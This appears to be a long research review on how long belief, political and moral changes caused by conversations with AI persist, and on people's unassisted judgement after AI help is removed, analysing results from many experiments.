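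Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also found that a second, corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how long the beliefs would last in people who were never corrected. We can't infer that from the two-month results from 2024, because people may see a false belief contradicted more often in everyday life than an accurate one.

### Accepting evidence and understanding it

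*Just the Facts* argues that many believers in conspiracy theories respond to evidence much more than psychologists have assumed. The AI was less persuasive when it called the theory false without giving evidence, which suggests that people weren't simply deferring to its verdict. Among participants whose belief had fallen, most said they were persuaded by facts and logic that addressed their own claims, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness.

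Evidence can also persuade people by making its source look knowledgeable. In the original version, the AI made about 26 factual claims per conversation, far more than anyone could check in a few minutes. A participant might weigh each claim against her theory, or she might decide that an AI this well informed was probably right. An AI that gives a verdict without reasons is less persuasive in either case. The short replies worked at least as well with about a third fewer claims, so the number of claims is probably not the whole explanation, though the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

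Across three experiments, the effect was about 2 points larger for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. But people with low trust still lowered their belief by about 11 points more than the control group. As in Boissin's experiment, where participants thought they might be talking to a human expert, the arguments kept most of their effect when people had less reason to defer to an AI.

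Participants' explanations are the closest thing in these studies to a record of why they held their new beliefs. But the researchers asked for only a sentence or two, right after the conversation, and they asked what people had found persuasive in the AI's comments, which invites people to mention the content. An answer such as "it gave facts I hadn't heard" would show that evidence had impressed someone, but not that she could repeat it, let alone explain it.

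In the moon landing example, a participant who understands the grounds for her belief can go further and explain that the flag looked spread out without wind because it had a rod along its top edge. If a friend objects that the flag also moved, she might work out that the astronauts set it swinging as they planted it and that there was no air to slow it down.

Even this participant has to trust the AI that the rod exists, since she has not inspected the flag. Almost everything people know about distant events comes from others, and trusting the AI was reasonable in the 2024 study. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims examined as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. But she understands only how the evidence supports the conclusion and relies on the adviser for evidence that is true, so she could have reasoned just as well from an invented fact.

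Participants' confidence is no substitute for a test of their understanding. Corbett and Tangen asked people how confident they were that they could explain the topic they had covered, but did not ask them to explain it. Those who had discussed their misconception with the AI averaged 76 out of 100, compared with 63 for those who had read the textbook passage. The control group, which had talked about subjects such as pets and firefighters, averaged 80. The higher confidence could therefore reflect better understanding or only the ease of a friendly conversation.

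## Political and moral views after a conversation with AI

Changes in political opinion after a conversation with AI fade more than the 2024 conspiracy study would suggest. In two large British studies, more than half of the effect had gone after a month, and most of it had gone after five to ten months. Changes in moral judgement seem to last longer, but researchers checked them after only two weeks.

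### One month after a political conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments in which AI models tried to persuade people in Britain to adopt positions on subjects such as housing, immigration and taxation. In the first, run in the winter of 2024–25, the researchers followed up a month later with people who had talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They randomly varied the model's instructions, for example telling it to present facts, tell stories or simply be as persuasive as possible. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average across the three experiments.

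Participants in the first experiment could have two conversations on different issues. Some read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o instead of having the first conversation. The table shows how many points out of 100 each treatment moved agreement compared with the control group, among people who answered both surveys.

| Treatment | Right after | One month later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
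| First conversation (one of ten issues) | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Second conversation (one of several hundred issues) | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
| Written message (one of the same ten issues) | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |

At first, talking with the AI was clearly more persuasive than reading its message, by 2.9 points in a direct comparison. A month later, that advantage had shrunk to about 0.1 points. The interval around the loss is wide, from 0.5 to 5.2 points, so part of the advantage may have remained.

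This is the opposite of what Greenwald's account of memory for one's own thoughts would predict. In the study of psychological misconceptions, conversation kept a slightly larger share of its effect than the textbook passage did. Together, the two studies give little reason to think that talking with an AI makes a change of view last longer than reading does. They also show the risk of choosing between methods on immediate results. A campaign that tested GPT-4o on the day would pay for conversations, even though results a month later might have led it to choose leaflets.

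In their American experiment, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Right afterwards, people who had talked with the pro-Harris AI were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who had talked with the pro-Trump AI. The pro-Trump AI raised the intention to vote for Trump by 2.2 points in the same comparison. Each AI mostly won over supporters of the other candidate, while making its own candidate's supporters more likely to say they would vote at all.

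More than a month later, about a third of the change in candidate preference remained according to the persistence coefficient, and about a quarter according to the less precise comparison of the randomly assigned groups. These figures are roughly in line with the British ones, although the coefficient is not a retention ratio. Participants would also have heard a lot about both candidates during that month, which could have made the effect of a nine-minute argument about a famous politician fade faster than the effect of one about housing policy.

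The AI changed voting intentions much more in Canada and Poland, by about 6 to 10 percentage points, than in the United States. Only the American experiment included a follow-up, so we don't know whether these larger effects also lasted. In Canada, the AI that supported the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the intention to vote for him by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told it not to use facts and evidence. We also don't know whether the change produced with facts fades more slowly.

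### AI and human persuaders after five to ten months

The study with the longest of these follow-ups compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn a bonus for each conversation. Participants discussed one of ten policy positions by text, typically for 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human.

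The AI was more persuasive than every human group. Compared with a control conversation, the online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, the canvassers by 6.9 and the debaters by 8.3, while the AI moved them by around 13 or 14. Coaching the debaters with the same AI raised their effect to 9.7 points. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as those debaters did, which cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

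In September 2026, the researchers invited all participants back. For the attitude studies, the follow-up came five to ten months after the conversation, with a median of ten months. The table covers the 2,782 people who rated the issues again.

| | Right after | Five to ten months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
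| AI's lead over humans | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

The AI kept 14% of its initial effect and the human persuaders kept 5%, but this difference doesn't show that change brought about by AI lasts longer. If the human persuaders had also kept 14%, their later effect would have been about 1 point and the AI's lead about 0.9 points, both well within the intervals. The AI may have been ahead after ten months because its initial effect was larger.

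Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are unlikely to come from careless answers or a wish to please the researchers. This argument is sound for the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't apply to the other 11.

The researchers' other conclusion concerns how carefully people thought. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, which left participants little time to find objections. According to the elaboration likelihood model, views formed with less scrutiny should fade sooner, so the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans', but as far as the researchers could tell, it did not. The AI's remaining lead also makes it unlikely that participants retained a much larger share of the humans' effect.

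But ten months may be too late to detect a difference in how fast the effects faded. If the AI's effect mostly faded in a week and the humans' effect took two months, both would have leveled off long before September. The researchers also did not measure how thoroughly people had weighed the arguments. A long message can discourage thought, but it can also give an interested reader more to think about. An early follow-up of the people who talked with the slowed-down AI would be a better test, because its messages were short enough to consider one at a time.

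### A second chance to donate

Changed opinions matter more if they change what people do. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had either a canvasser or an AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ask participants to donate to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

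About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and again decided how much to give. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. Originally, people who had talked with the AI gave 14.7 pence more than those who had talked with a canvasser. This time they gave 1.4 pence more, with an interval from 2.2 pence less to 5 pence more.

The experiment could easily have missed a lasting effect on donations, so the results don't show that opinions last and actions don't. If the AI had kept 14% of its lead over the canvassers, as it kept 14% of its effect on opinions, the difference would have been about 2 pence. The two follow-ups also measured different things, since re-rating a policy repeats an old answer, while the second donation was a new decision with new money. A participant might still believe everything the AI had told her about the charity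 but feel that she had already done her share.

Opinions are also an unreliable guide to action in the short term. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared many versions of AI persuasion and found that the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Instructing the AI to give information about the issue had a relatively large effect on attitudes but no such advantage for behaviour. A lasting opinion on immigration is therefore weak evidence of whether the person will sign a petition about it.

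### The shape of the decay

The British results after one month and after five to ten months don't fit a constant rate of decay. Take 39% as the share left after 30 days, halfway between 36% and 42%. If the effect shrank by the same proportion every day, the share left after t days would be:

share left = 0.39^(t/30)

The effect would halve about every 22 days, leaving less than 1% after five months and less than 0.01% after ten. By then, an initial effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point, but the measured effect was 1.9 points. Even the lower end of the interval, 0.4 points, is 3% of the original effect.

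One explanation is that the effect has two parts, one that fades quickly and one that stays. If 14% stays for good, the rest has to fade somewhat faster than before to leave 39% after a month:

share left = 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.29^(t/30)

The fast part then halves about every 17 days. Another possibility is a power curve like the one that fitted the television ads. If the exponent is chosen to give 39% after a month, the curve is (1 + t)^−0.274, where t is in days.

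| Days since the conversation | Constant rate | Fast part and lasting part | Power curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 80% | 78% | 57% |
| 14 | 64% | 62% | 48% |
| 30 | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 60 | 15% | 21% | 32% |
| 300 | under 0.01% | 14% | 21% |

The two-part curve matches the observed shares at 30 and 300 days by construction, since two adjustable numbers can always fit two results. The power curve predicts 21% at 300 days, which is also compatible with the data. Follow-ups after one week and two months would show which curve fits better. In the long run, the power curve keeps falling while the two-part curve levels off.

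These curves join results from two experiments that used different sets of AI models. Conversations in the later experiment also lasted longer, and all its models were told to provide information, while GPT-4o in the earlier experiment used a mixture of strategies. A constant rate could still be right if the later conversations kept about 82% of their effect after a month, twice as much as the earlier ones. That seems unlikely, but only a study that follows the same people from the first week to the tenth month could rule it out.

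An average also doesn't show who kept the new view. The remaining 1.9 points could mean that everyone stayed about 2 points from where they began, or that about one person in seven kept a full 12.9-point change while the others went back completely. In the second case, it would be worth asking the people who kept their new view why the change lasted.

### Moral judgements after two weeks

Political opinions often depend on facts, such as what a policy costs. Moral judgements depend more on principles, which people might give up less easily. Lyu and colleagues tested this with two versions of GPT-4o. One argued as a deontologist, judging actions by moral rules, and the other as a utilitarian, judging them by their consequences for everyone's well-being. If a driverless car can't avoid a crash, for example, a utilitarian would want it to minimise deaths, while a deontologist might insist that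 it never deliberately sacrifice its passenger.

Participants first judged the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed them with one of the two AIs, in about 49 exchanges per person. The researchers measured people's inclination towards rules separately from their inclination towards consequences, so one score could rise without the other falling.

The deontological AI strengthened people's inclination towards rules, and the utilitarian AI strengthened their inclination towards consequences. Each left the other inclination roughly unchanged. The two groups had started out almost identical. Two weeks after the conversations, 59% of the difference seen immediately afterwards remained on rules, and 74% remained on consequences.

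These shares are well above the political results at one month, but they were measured after only two weeks. Based on the curves in the table, political conversations would have kept 48% to 64% of their effect after 14 days. With about 60 people in each group, the moral study can't show that its effects were more durable than that. Its participants had also spent far longer with the AI, and they judged the same dilemmas they had discussed. New dilemmas might have produced a smaller difference.

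As noted earlier, Teng and colleagues report that their chatbot's effect grew over two weeks, although the two later ratings did not differ significantly. The average immorality ratings give little support for growth either:

| Conversations | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control conversations, same 47 people | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
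| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Control conversations, same 26 people | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, ratings fell by another 0.17 points over the two weeks, but ratings of the control scenarios fell by the same amount. The effect relative to the control conversations was therefore 0.47 points at both the start and the end of that period.

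Where the chatbot had argued for strictness, the effect rose from 1.25 points to 1.52 over two weeks. But this result rests on 26 people, whose ratings had become much more spread out, so a few large changes could account for it. The results are consistent with an effect that lasted two weeks with little loss in a small group of mostly young adults recruited through a university, but they don't support the claim that it strengthened.

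Participants also said how severely the wrongdoer should be punished. Right after the conversation, these answers had moved a little in the chatbot's direction, but by the follow-up there was no overall difference from the control conversations. This is strange if people had really come to see the behaviour differently, because someone who now thinks it less wrong for a manager to promote his relative would normally want a milder penalty too. Teng and colleagues note that they told the chatbot to change only the immorality ratings, and that people may decide on punishment separately. Still, the change seems to have lasted best on the question the chatbot was told to influence.

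The researchers suggest that AI's influence may last longer than people's, because earlier experiments found that conformity to other people's opinions wears off within about three days. But those experiments did not involve a conversation full of arguments. The canvassers in Miami changed attitudes for at least three months, and the one study here that randomly assigned human and AI persuaders found no clear difference in the share of the effect that lasted.

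### Learning about intellectual humility

A conversation can also be about how to form views in general. Mahjabin and Baten had an AI teach people about intellectual humility. The AI explained the idea, then asked participants to apply it to situations, judge examples and invent their own, with questions that built on their answers. This is closer to tutoring than to persuasion, and it made participants do more of the thinking than an AI that supplies 37 claims does.

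The effect was the same size two weeks later as right afterwards, but the data are also consistent with a loss of about half, so this doesn't prove that the effects of tutoring last better than those of persuasion. People also changed by quite different amounts. Right after the conversation, 14.5% of the treated group had improved by more than measurement error could easily explain, compared with 4.5% of the control group.

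The result is surprising because much longer efforts have failed. Mahjabin and Baten mention a five-week philosophy course that introduced students to intellectual humility without reliably increasing it. The AI's questions may have been a better method. But participants described their own humility shortly after a lesson on why humility is good, and the control group had no such lesson. Someone could remember for two weeks that open-minded people welcome objections, and answer accordingly, without becoming any more open to disagreement in practice.

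### When opposed conclusions both last

In an experiment by Lyu and colleagues, participants were randomly assigned to talk with a deontological or a utilitarian AI. Two weeks later, those who had talked with the deontological AI were still more inclined towards rules, and those who had talked with the utilitarian AI were still more inclined towards consequences. The two theories give conflicting answers in many dilemmas and can't both be right about those, so a conclusion can last whether or not it is correct.

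The chatbot used by Teng and colleagues made some judgements stricter and others more lenient, but this does not establish that opposed conclusions last. The direction depended on where people started, and both kinds of change brought them closer to the middle of the scale, so they could have been converging on a moderate view. Researchers would need to push similar people in opposite directions, as Lyu and colleagues did. Lin and colleagues also did this with their pro-Harris and pro-Trump AIs, but their comparison of the two groups a month later was too imprecise to show whether the opposing effects lasted.

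Durability could still be some evidence of correctness if wrong conclusions faded faster than right ones. Suppose people reach 100 conclusions with an AI adviser, 60 right and 40 wrong. If 70% of each kind last, 42 right and 28 wrong conclusions remain, so 60% are still right. If 70% of the right ones last but only 35% of the wrong ones do, 42 right and 14 wrong conclusions remain, so 75% are right.

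People don't seem to filter out many inaccurate claims during the conversation itself. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the instructions that made the most persuasive models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

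Everyday life may correct some factual errors afterwards. A person who is wrong about when a shop closes will eventually find it locked. But someone who has come to care more about rules than consequences will rarely encounter such decisive evidence, and if her friends agree with her, the view may last for years. Two weeks later, these participants' views depended partly on which of two AIs they had been randomly assigned, which should also bother philosophers who doubt that moral questions have correct answers.

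## What people can do once the AI is taken away

Two months after talking with an AI, someone may still accept that the moon landings happened but be no better than before at judging the next conspiracy theory she hears. To find out, researchers have to give her a new claim to judge without the AI. This tests her understanding of the reasons more directly than asking her to rate the old claim again, because remembering her earlier conclusion doesn't help her judge a claim she has never seen.

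### Judging the news alone

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) ran such a test over a month in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. They recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain, of whom 67 completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o, and then judged them again. GPT-4o could search the web and had instructions to correct participants' mistakes. Finally, participants judged new headlines alone.

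With the AI's help, accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in the first session, 15 in the second and 26 in the third. If people had also been learning to spot fakes, their accuracy at the start of each session should have risen over the month, but it was 6.8 points lower in week four than in week zero (with an interval from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise). This doesn't establish that starting accuracy fell, but it makes a sizeable improvement unlikely.

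Accuracy on new headlines judged straight after using the AI fell by 15.3 points, as mentioned earlier, almost entirely because people missed more fakes. The researchers suspect that people came to depend on the AI within a session, or were tired after using it, and partly recovered before the next one. But accuracy before using the AI also fell, by only 8.5 points less. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives an interval of −3.5 to 20.5 points for that difference, so both falls could be part of one general decline. The study had no group without AI, as the researchers acknowledge, and boredom or a few unusually convincing fakes in the last session could also have lowered scores.

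The test may also have required a different skill from the one the AI demonstrated. In a small pilot, GPT-4o classified every item correctly when it could search the web, but only about 43% with just the headline and picture. By week four, one participant said the AI had taught them to check whether other credible sources carried a story. That is good advice, but of little use to someone who has only a headline and a picture.

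Participants also agreed with the AI more as the month went on. Expressions of agreement such as "you're right" rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, while signs of independent thinking, such as "I think" or "maybe", stayed at about 7%. Rani and colleagues see this as consistent with growing reliance on the AI. Relying on it was reasonable, however, because before the study began they had removed the items that the AI misclassified. Counting phrases is also a crude way to measure independent thinking, since "I think you're right" contains signs of both agreement and independent thinking.

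### Giving up when the help stops

People may do worse alone because they can't solve a problem or because they stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured both in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. "Persistence" in their title means continuing to try at a task, not how long a change of view lasts.

In their first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had already been given the solutions, while a control group worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The researchers repeated the procedure with improvements in two further experiments, one with fractions and one with reading comprehension. The table shows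 average results for the three final problems.

| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

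Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in their first experiment. To remove people who could not do basic fractions, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more people who were weak at fractions. In the second experiment, they instead based exclusions on three easy problems that everyone did alone at the start. This removed similar shares of both groups, so the second experiment's 6-point gap in solving is a better estimate than the first's 17-point gap.

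Skipped problems counted as wrong, and in each experiment the difference between groups in skip rate was about half the difference in solve rate. Reduced effort could therefore explain up to about half of the drop in performance. The true share is probably smaller, because some people who skipped a problem would have failed it anyway.

The rest of the AI group's disadvantage doesn't necessarily mean that using the AI damaged anyone's ability. The control group had just practised on its own, while many people in the AI group had not. One of the three final fraction problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared among the practice problems, so someone who had worked it out ten minutes earlier had an advantage over someone who had asked the AI for the answer. The experiments are good evidence that getting answers from an AI is a poor substitute for practice. They don't show how long the disadvantage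 lasts, because people did the final problems immediately after the AI was taken away.

### Errors that outlast the adviser

People may keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*) studied this with a simulated medical task that needed no expertise. Participants looked at pictures of tissue with dark and light cells, and diagnosed an invented disease by judging which colour was more common. Some of them also saw a label above each picture with a diagnosis from an invented AI. The labels were correct for 50 of the 60 pictures, but always wrong for those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

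Participants then diagnosed 25 more pictures without the AI's labels. They still made the AI's particular mistake more often than people who had never seen its labels, although they made almost no mistakes on other pictures with a clear majority of one colour. The researchers suggest that people may have been slow to start looking carefully again, or may have learned a new rule from the AI. Slowness alone would not easily explain why the mistakes were confined to the kind of picture the AI had got wrong.

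Some of the later pictures had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither diagnosis was correct. People who had used the AI gave the answer that matched its bias 58% of the time, compared with 43% for people who had not. They had extended the AI's error to a kind of picture it had never labelled.

In another experiment, practising without the AI first did not protect people from copying its errors. People who began without the AI misdiagnosed 7% of the critical pictures, then 37% once the AI's labels appeared. Those who began with the AI misdiagnosed 37%, and still misdiagnosed 33% after it was removed. About four in five participants said they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations, so noticing errors did not reliably stop people from copying the AI.

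The same researchers have since replicated the result. In a preregistered experiment with 243 people, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, added a group that never had the AI and warned some of the others in advance that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. These are the error rates on the critical pictures:

| Group | First part | Final part, no AI for anyone |
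|---|---|---|
| AI in the first part, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI in the first part, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

People who had used the AI still made significantly more errors in the final part than those who never had it, but only if they had not been warned. The researchers conclude that the warning reduced the carry-over. However, warned and unwarned users did not differ significantly from each other in the final part, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that the warning worked. An earlier experiment in the same paper is better evidence, because warned participants made fewer errors overall.

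A different team found similar evidence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI's answer. Interacting with the AI increased their own bias. This is not an exact replication, because the AI stayed and people answered each time before seeing its answer, but it suggests that the effect isn't limited to one task.

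In experiments Vicente and Matute reported in 2023, people's errors continued for minutes after the biased recommendations stopped. Vicente and Matute wrote that such recommendations can influence people "in the long term", but the experiments don't show this because participants did the unassisted part in the same session.

### Hints instead of answers

The AI in the fraction experiments would give a full solution to anyone who asked, and 61% of the AI group in the second experiment said they had used it mainly for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems on their own, compared with 76% among those who had asked for hints or clarification. But people chose how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed from the start. Those who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group, even though neither group had any help. The non-users were probably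 better at fractions or more motivated, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints.

In a field experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025), students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better during practice but worse once it was taken away. Other students used a version with restrictions meant to support learning. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* reports that this version largely avoided the harm, while Liu and colleagues describe the harm as only partly reduced. On either account, students who used the restricted version did not end up clearly ahead of those who had practised without AI.

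*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) tested an AI support system in a university course on mathematical proof. Proofs are especially relevant because students have to supply the reasons for a conclusion. Researchers randomly assigned 75 students to get the system earlier than 78 others. While only they had access, the early group scored 2.6 points higher on homework. On a later midterm exam without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the other group 71.5, which was not a significant difference. With so few students, the exam could have missed a benefit or harm of a few points, but there is no sign that the better homework reflected better reasoning.

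*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links the availability of AI to lower retention. It uses almost 6,700 answers that students gave between 2020 and 2025, under supervision and without AI, to questions on 66 mathematics topics. The researchers selected the questions at random but did not randomly assign access to AI during learning, so other changes in those years may have contributed to the lower retention.

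Other studies show that a conversation with an AI can build a skill. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors in British classrooms supervised LearnLM, an AI model that Google developed for teaching. Its help almost certainly prepared students better for a new problem than pre-written hints did. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that it also beat human tutors working alone, but that figure doesn't measure the size of the advantage. *StudentBench* (2026) found that an hour with an AI tutor raised scores on new questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, as much as an hour with a human tutor did. Students took the second test straight after the lesson, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement lasted.

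Rani and colleagues found weak evidence of the same pattern in their news conversations. When the AI asked guiding questions, people tended to be slightly less accurate during the conversation but more accurate afterwards on new fake headlines. The correlation with later accuracy was barely significant, and the researchers examined about twenty conversational strategies, so it may be a chance result. Still, a question that slows someone down during a conversation could plausibly help them later. A test that scores only assisted answers would miss that benefit and make the AI that asked the question look worse.

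### A verdict without the skill

Together, these experiments and the follow-ups of factual beliefs suggest that people can retain a specific conclusion without getting better at reaching or checking it themselves. Suppose a woman discusses four headlines with an AI and learns that two are fake. A month later, she may still remember which two but judge four new headlines no better than chance. Researchers would find a lasting correction if they retested her on the old headlines, but no learning if they used new ones.

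This contrast comes mostly from comparing separate studies. Rani and colleagues could have tested it in the same people, because their later sessions included two items participants had already seen. But they left these items out of their analysis of unassisted accuracy, so we don't know whether participants kept the verdicts the AI had helped them reach.

Participants in the 2019 deliberative poll mostly lost their new policy opinions but stayed more engaged with politics, which could help them form other opinions.

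Poor unassisted performance doesn't always mean that someone failed to understand, either. Everyone in the tissue experiments had shown in practice trials that they knew the rule, and they only had to look at the picture to apply it. They seem to have had what they needed and not used it. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a related change in an experiment with 290 people. Some worked with an AI that recommended answers and others with one designed around hypotheses. Those who received recommendations needed less evidence before deciding, which changed the kinds of errors they made. A measure of accuracy alone would have missed this, because both groups performed equally well. Experts were as susceptible to the change as novices.

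Unassisted ability matters even if the AI will always be there, because people need some ability of their own to notice when it is wrong. Few people mind needing a calculator for long division, but a calculator is almost never wrong. The tissue experiments are discouraging because people accepted many wrong answers on a task they could do almost perfectly without help.

### From fractions to moral and political questions

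Researchers can check whether someone solved a fraction problem or spotted a fake headline, but they can't mark her view of immigration or favouritism right or wrong, so they can't measure whether its accuracy fell after she talked with an AI. They would have to judge how well she gives reasons and answers objections.

The reading experiment comes closest to testing political deliberation. Each question presented two short texts, and in many the second challenged the first. For example, one analyst warned that abolishing library fines would lead to longer queues and tighter budgets, and two researchers replied that such problems fade after a few years. Participants had to choose how the researchers would respond to the analyst. Following an objection is part of deliberation, and people who had just lost the AI did it less well. But they only had to pick someone else's reply from four options,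 not weigh the arguments or form a view.

Effort might also work differently for moral and political questions than for fractions. People who earn the same whatever they answer have little reason to struggle with fractions, but they may try harder on a moral question that matters to them. On the other hand, nobody marks a political opinion, so a person who stops thinking too early may never find out.

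The tissue samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells are a more worrying parallel. When the evidence favoured neither answer, people leaned towards the AI's earlier mistakes. Many moral questions also lack decisive evidence, so an adviser's general leaning might influence how people answer new ones. The experiment by Lyu and colleagues is consistent with this, since people still leaned towards their AI's moral theory two weeks later. However, they were judging dilemmas they had already discussed with it. People also have convictions about right and wrong that they don't have about an invented disease, and these could limit the AI's influence.

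Missed practice may do less harm in moral and political life than in mathematics. In the fraction experiments, people without AI worked through the practice problems alone, but there are many political questions that people would not think about at all if they didn't discuss them with an AI. A conversation in which the AI supplied most of the arguments could still lead a person to reflect more than she otherwise would have, even if she would have learned more by working the question out herself.

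## Whether a lasting conclusion is an understood one

Lyu and colleagues take the persistence of moral views over two weeks as a sign that people had internalised the AI's arguments, and they have good reason to. Politeness and the pressure of a stream of fluent messages should both wear off once people answer alone. Reasons last longer because a person who has grasped them can work out the conclusion again. If she forgets what she decided about the manager who promoted his relative, she can ask herself whether he passed over a better candidate, and will probably reach the same answer.

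In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, 274 Americans discussed the dilemmas with the rule-based AI, discussed them with the consequence-based AI, or judged them alone. All then gave their opinions on 11 proposed policies that the AIs had not discussed, such as compulsory organ donation and legal assisted dying. According to a mediation analysis, the rule-based AI made people more inclined towards rules, which made them less willing to vote for any of the 11 policies. Participants weren't repeating earlier answers, so they seem to have taken something more general from the conversations.

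The influence on participants' policy views may not have come from an understanding of moral rules, though. The policies included abortion rights, gun restrictions, mandatory vaccination and the death penalty, and careful thought about moral rules is unlikely to lead someone to oppose all of them. Lyu and colleagues suggest that participants became more wary of taking part in anything that might violate a moral value, and so preferred the status quo. People can pick up such caution without being able to name the rule that a policy breaks. The scoring of the dilemmas doesn't separate caution from principle either, because someone who rejected every proposed action would get the highest possible score for following rules. Participants answered the policy questions in the same session as the conversations, so the experiment doesn't show whether this wider influence lasts.

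### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Persistence is a sign of understanding only if conclusions without good grounds tend to fade. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested what happens to a belief when people learn that all the evidence for it was invented. They gave Stanford students case studies of a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, including each firefighter's answers to a test of willingness to take risks. Half the students read that the successful firefighter was the risk-taker, and the other half that he was the cautious one.

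In their second experiment, with 60 students, the researchers asked some to write an explanation of the link between risk-taking and success. They then told these students, and some of those who had written nothing, that both case studies were fictitious and that each student's version had been picked at random. Finally, students predicted how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option in five new test questions. The table shows the predicted percentage for successful firefighters minus that for unsuccessful ones.

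| Group | Read that risk-takers succeed | Read that cautious people succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned that the cases were fictitious, wrote no explanation | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Learned that the cases were fictitious after writing an explanation | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Learned that the cases were fictitious, wrote no explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

The gap would have disappeared if the students had given up their beliefs along with the evidence. Among those who had written no explanation, it was less than half as large as in the group that still trusted the cases. Among those who had written one, it was only about a sixth smaller than in that group. This comparison probably overstates slightly how well the explainers' beliefs lasted, because writing an explanation might also have widened the gap in the group that still trusted the cases. Each figure comes from just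 ten students, but the effect of explaining was statistically significant on a combined measure of their beliefs.

The students' explanations suggest why the beliefs survived. Some imagined a brave firefighter rescuing people from a burning building while a timid one stood by, and others imagined a careful firefighter weighing the dangers while a reckless one put lives at risk by rushing in. Each story makes the link it describes plausible without the case studies. One student who had read that risk-takers succeed told the researchers it would be "impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative", although they had just convinced half the students that it was.

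These students could have passed much of a test of understanding, because they could state a reason, explain how it supported their conclusion and apply it to firefighters they had not read about. But the two groups reached opposite conclusions, so at least one group was wrong. People can therefore explain a conclusion coherently without having good grounds for it.

As Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, keeping a belief after losing the original evidence can be reasonable. The case studies might have reminded a student of real firefighters she had read about, and that evidence would still count after she learned the cases were fictitious. But the evidence that came to mind depended on which version she happened to read, and the correction did not prompt her to look for evidence on the other side.

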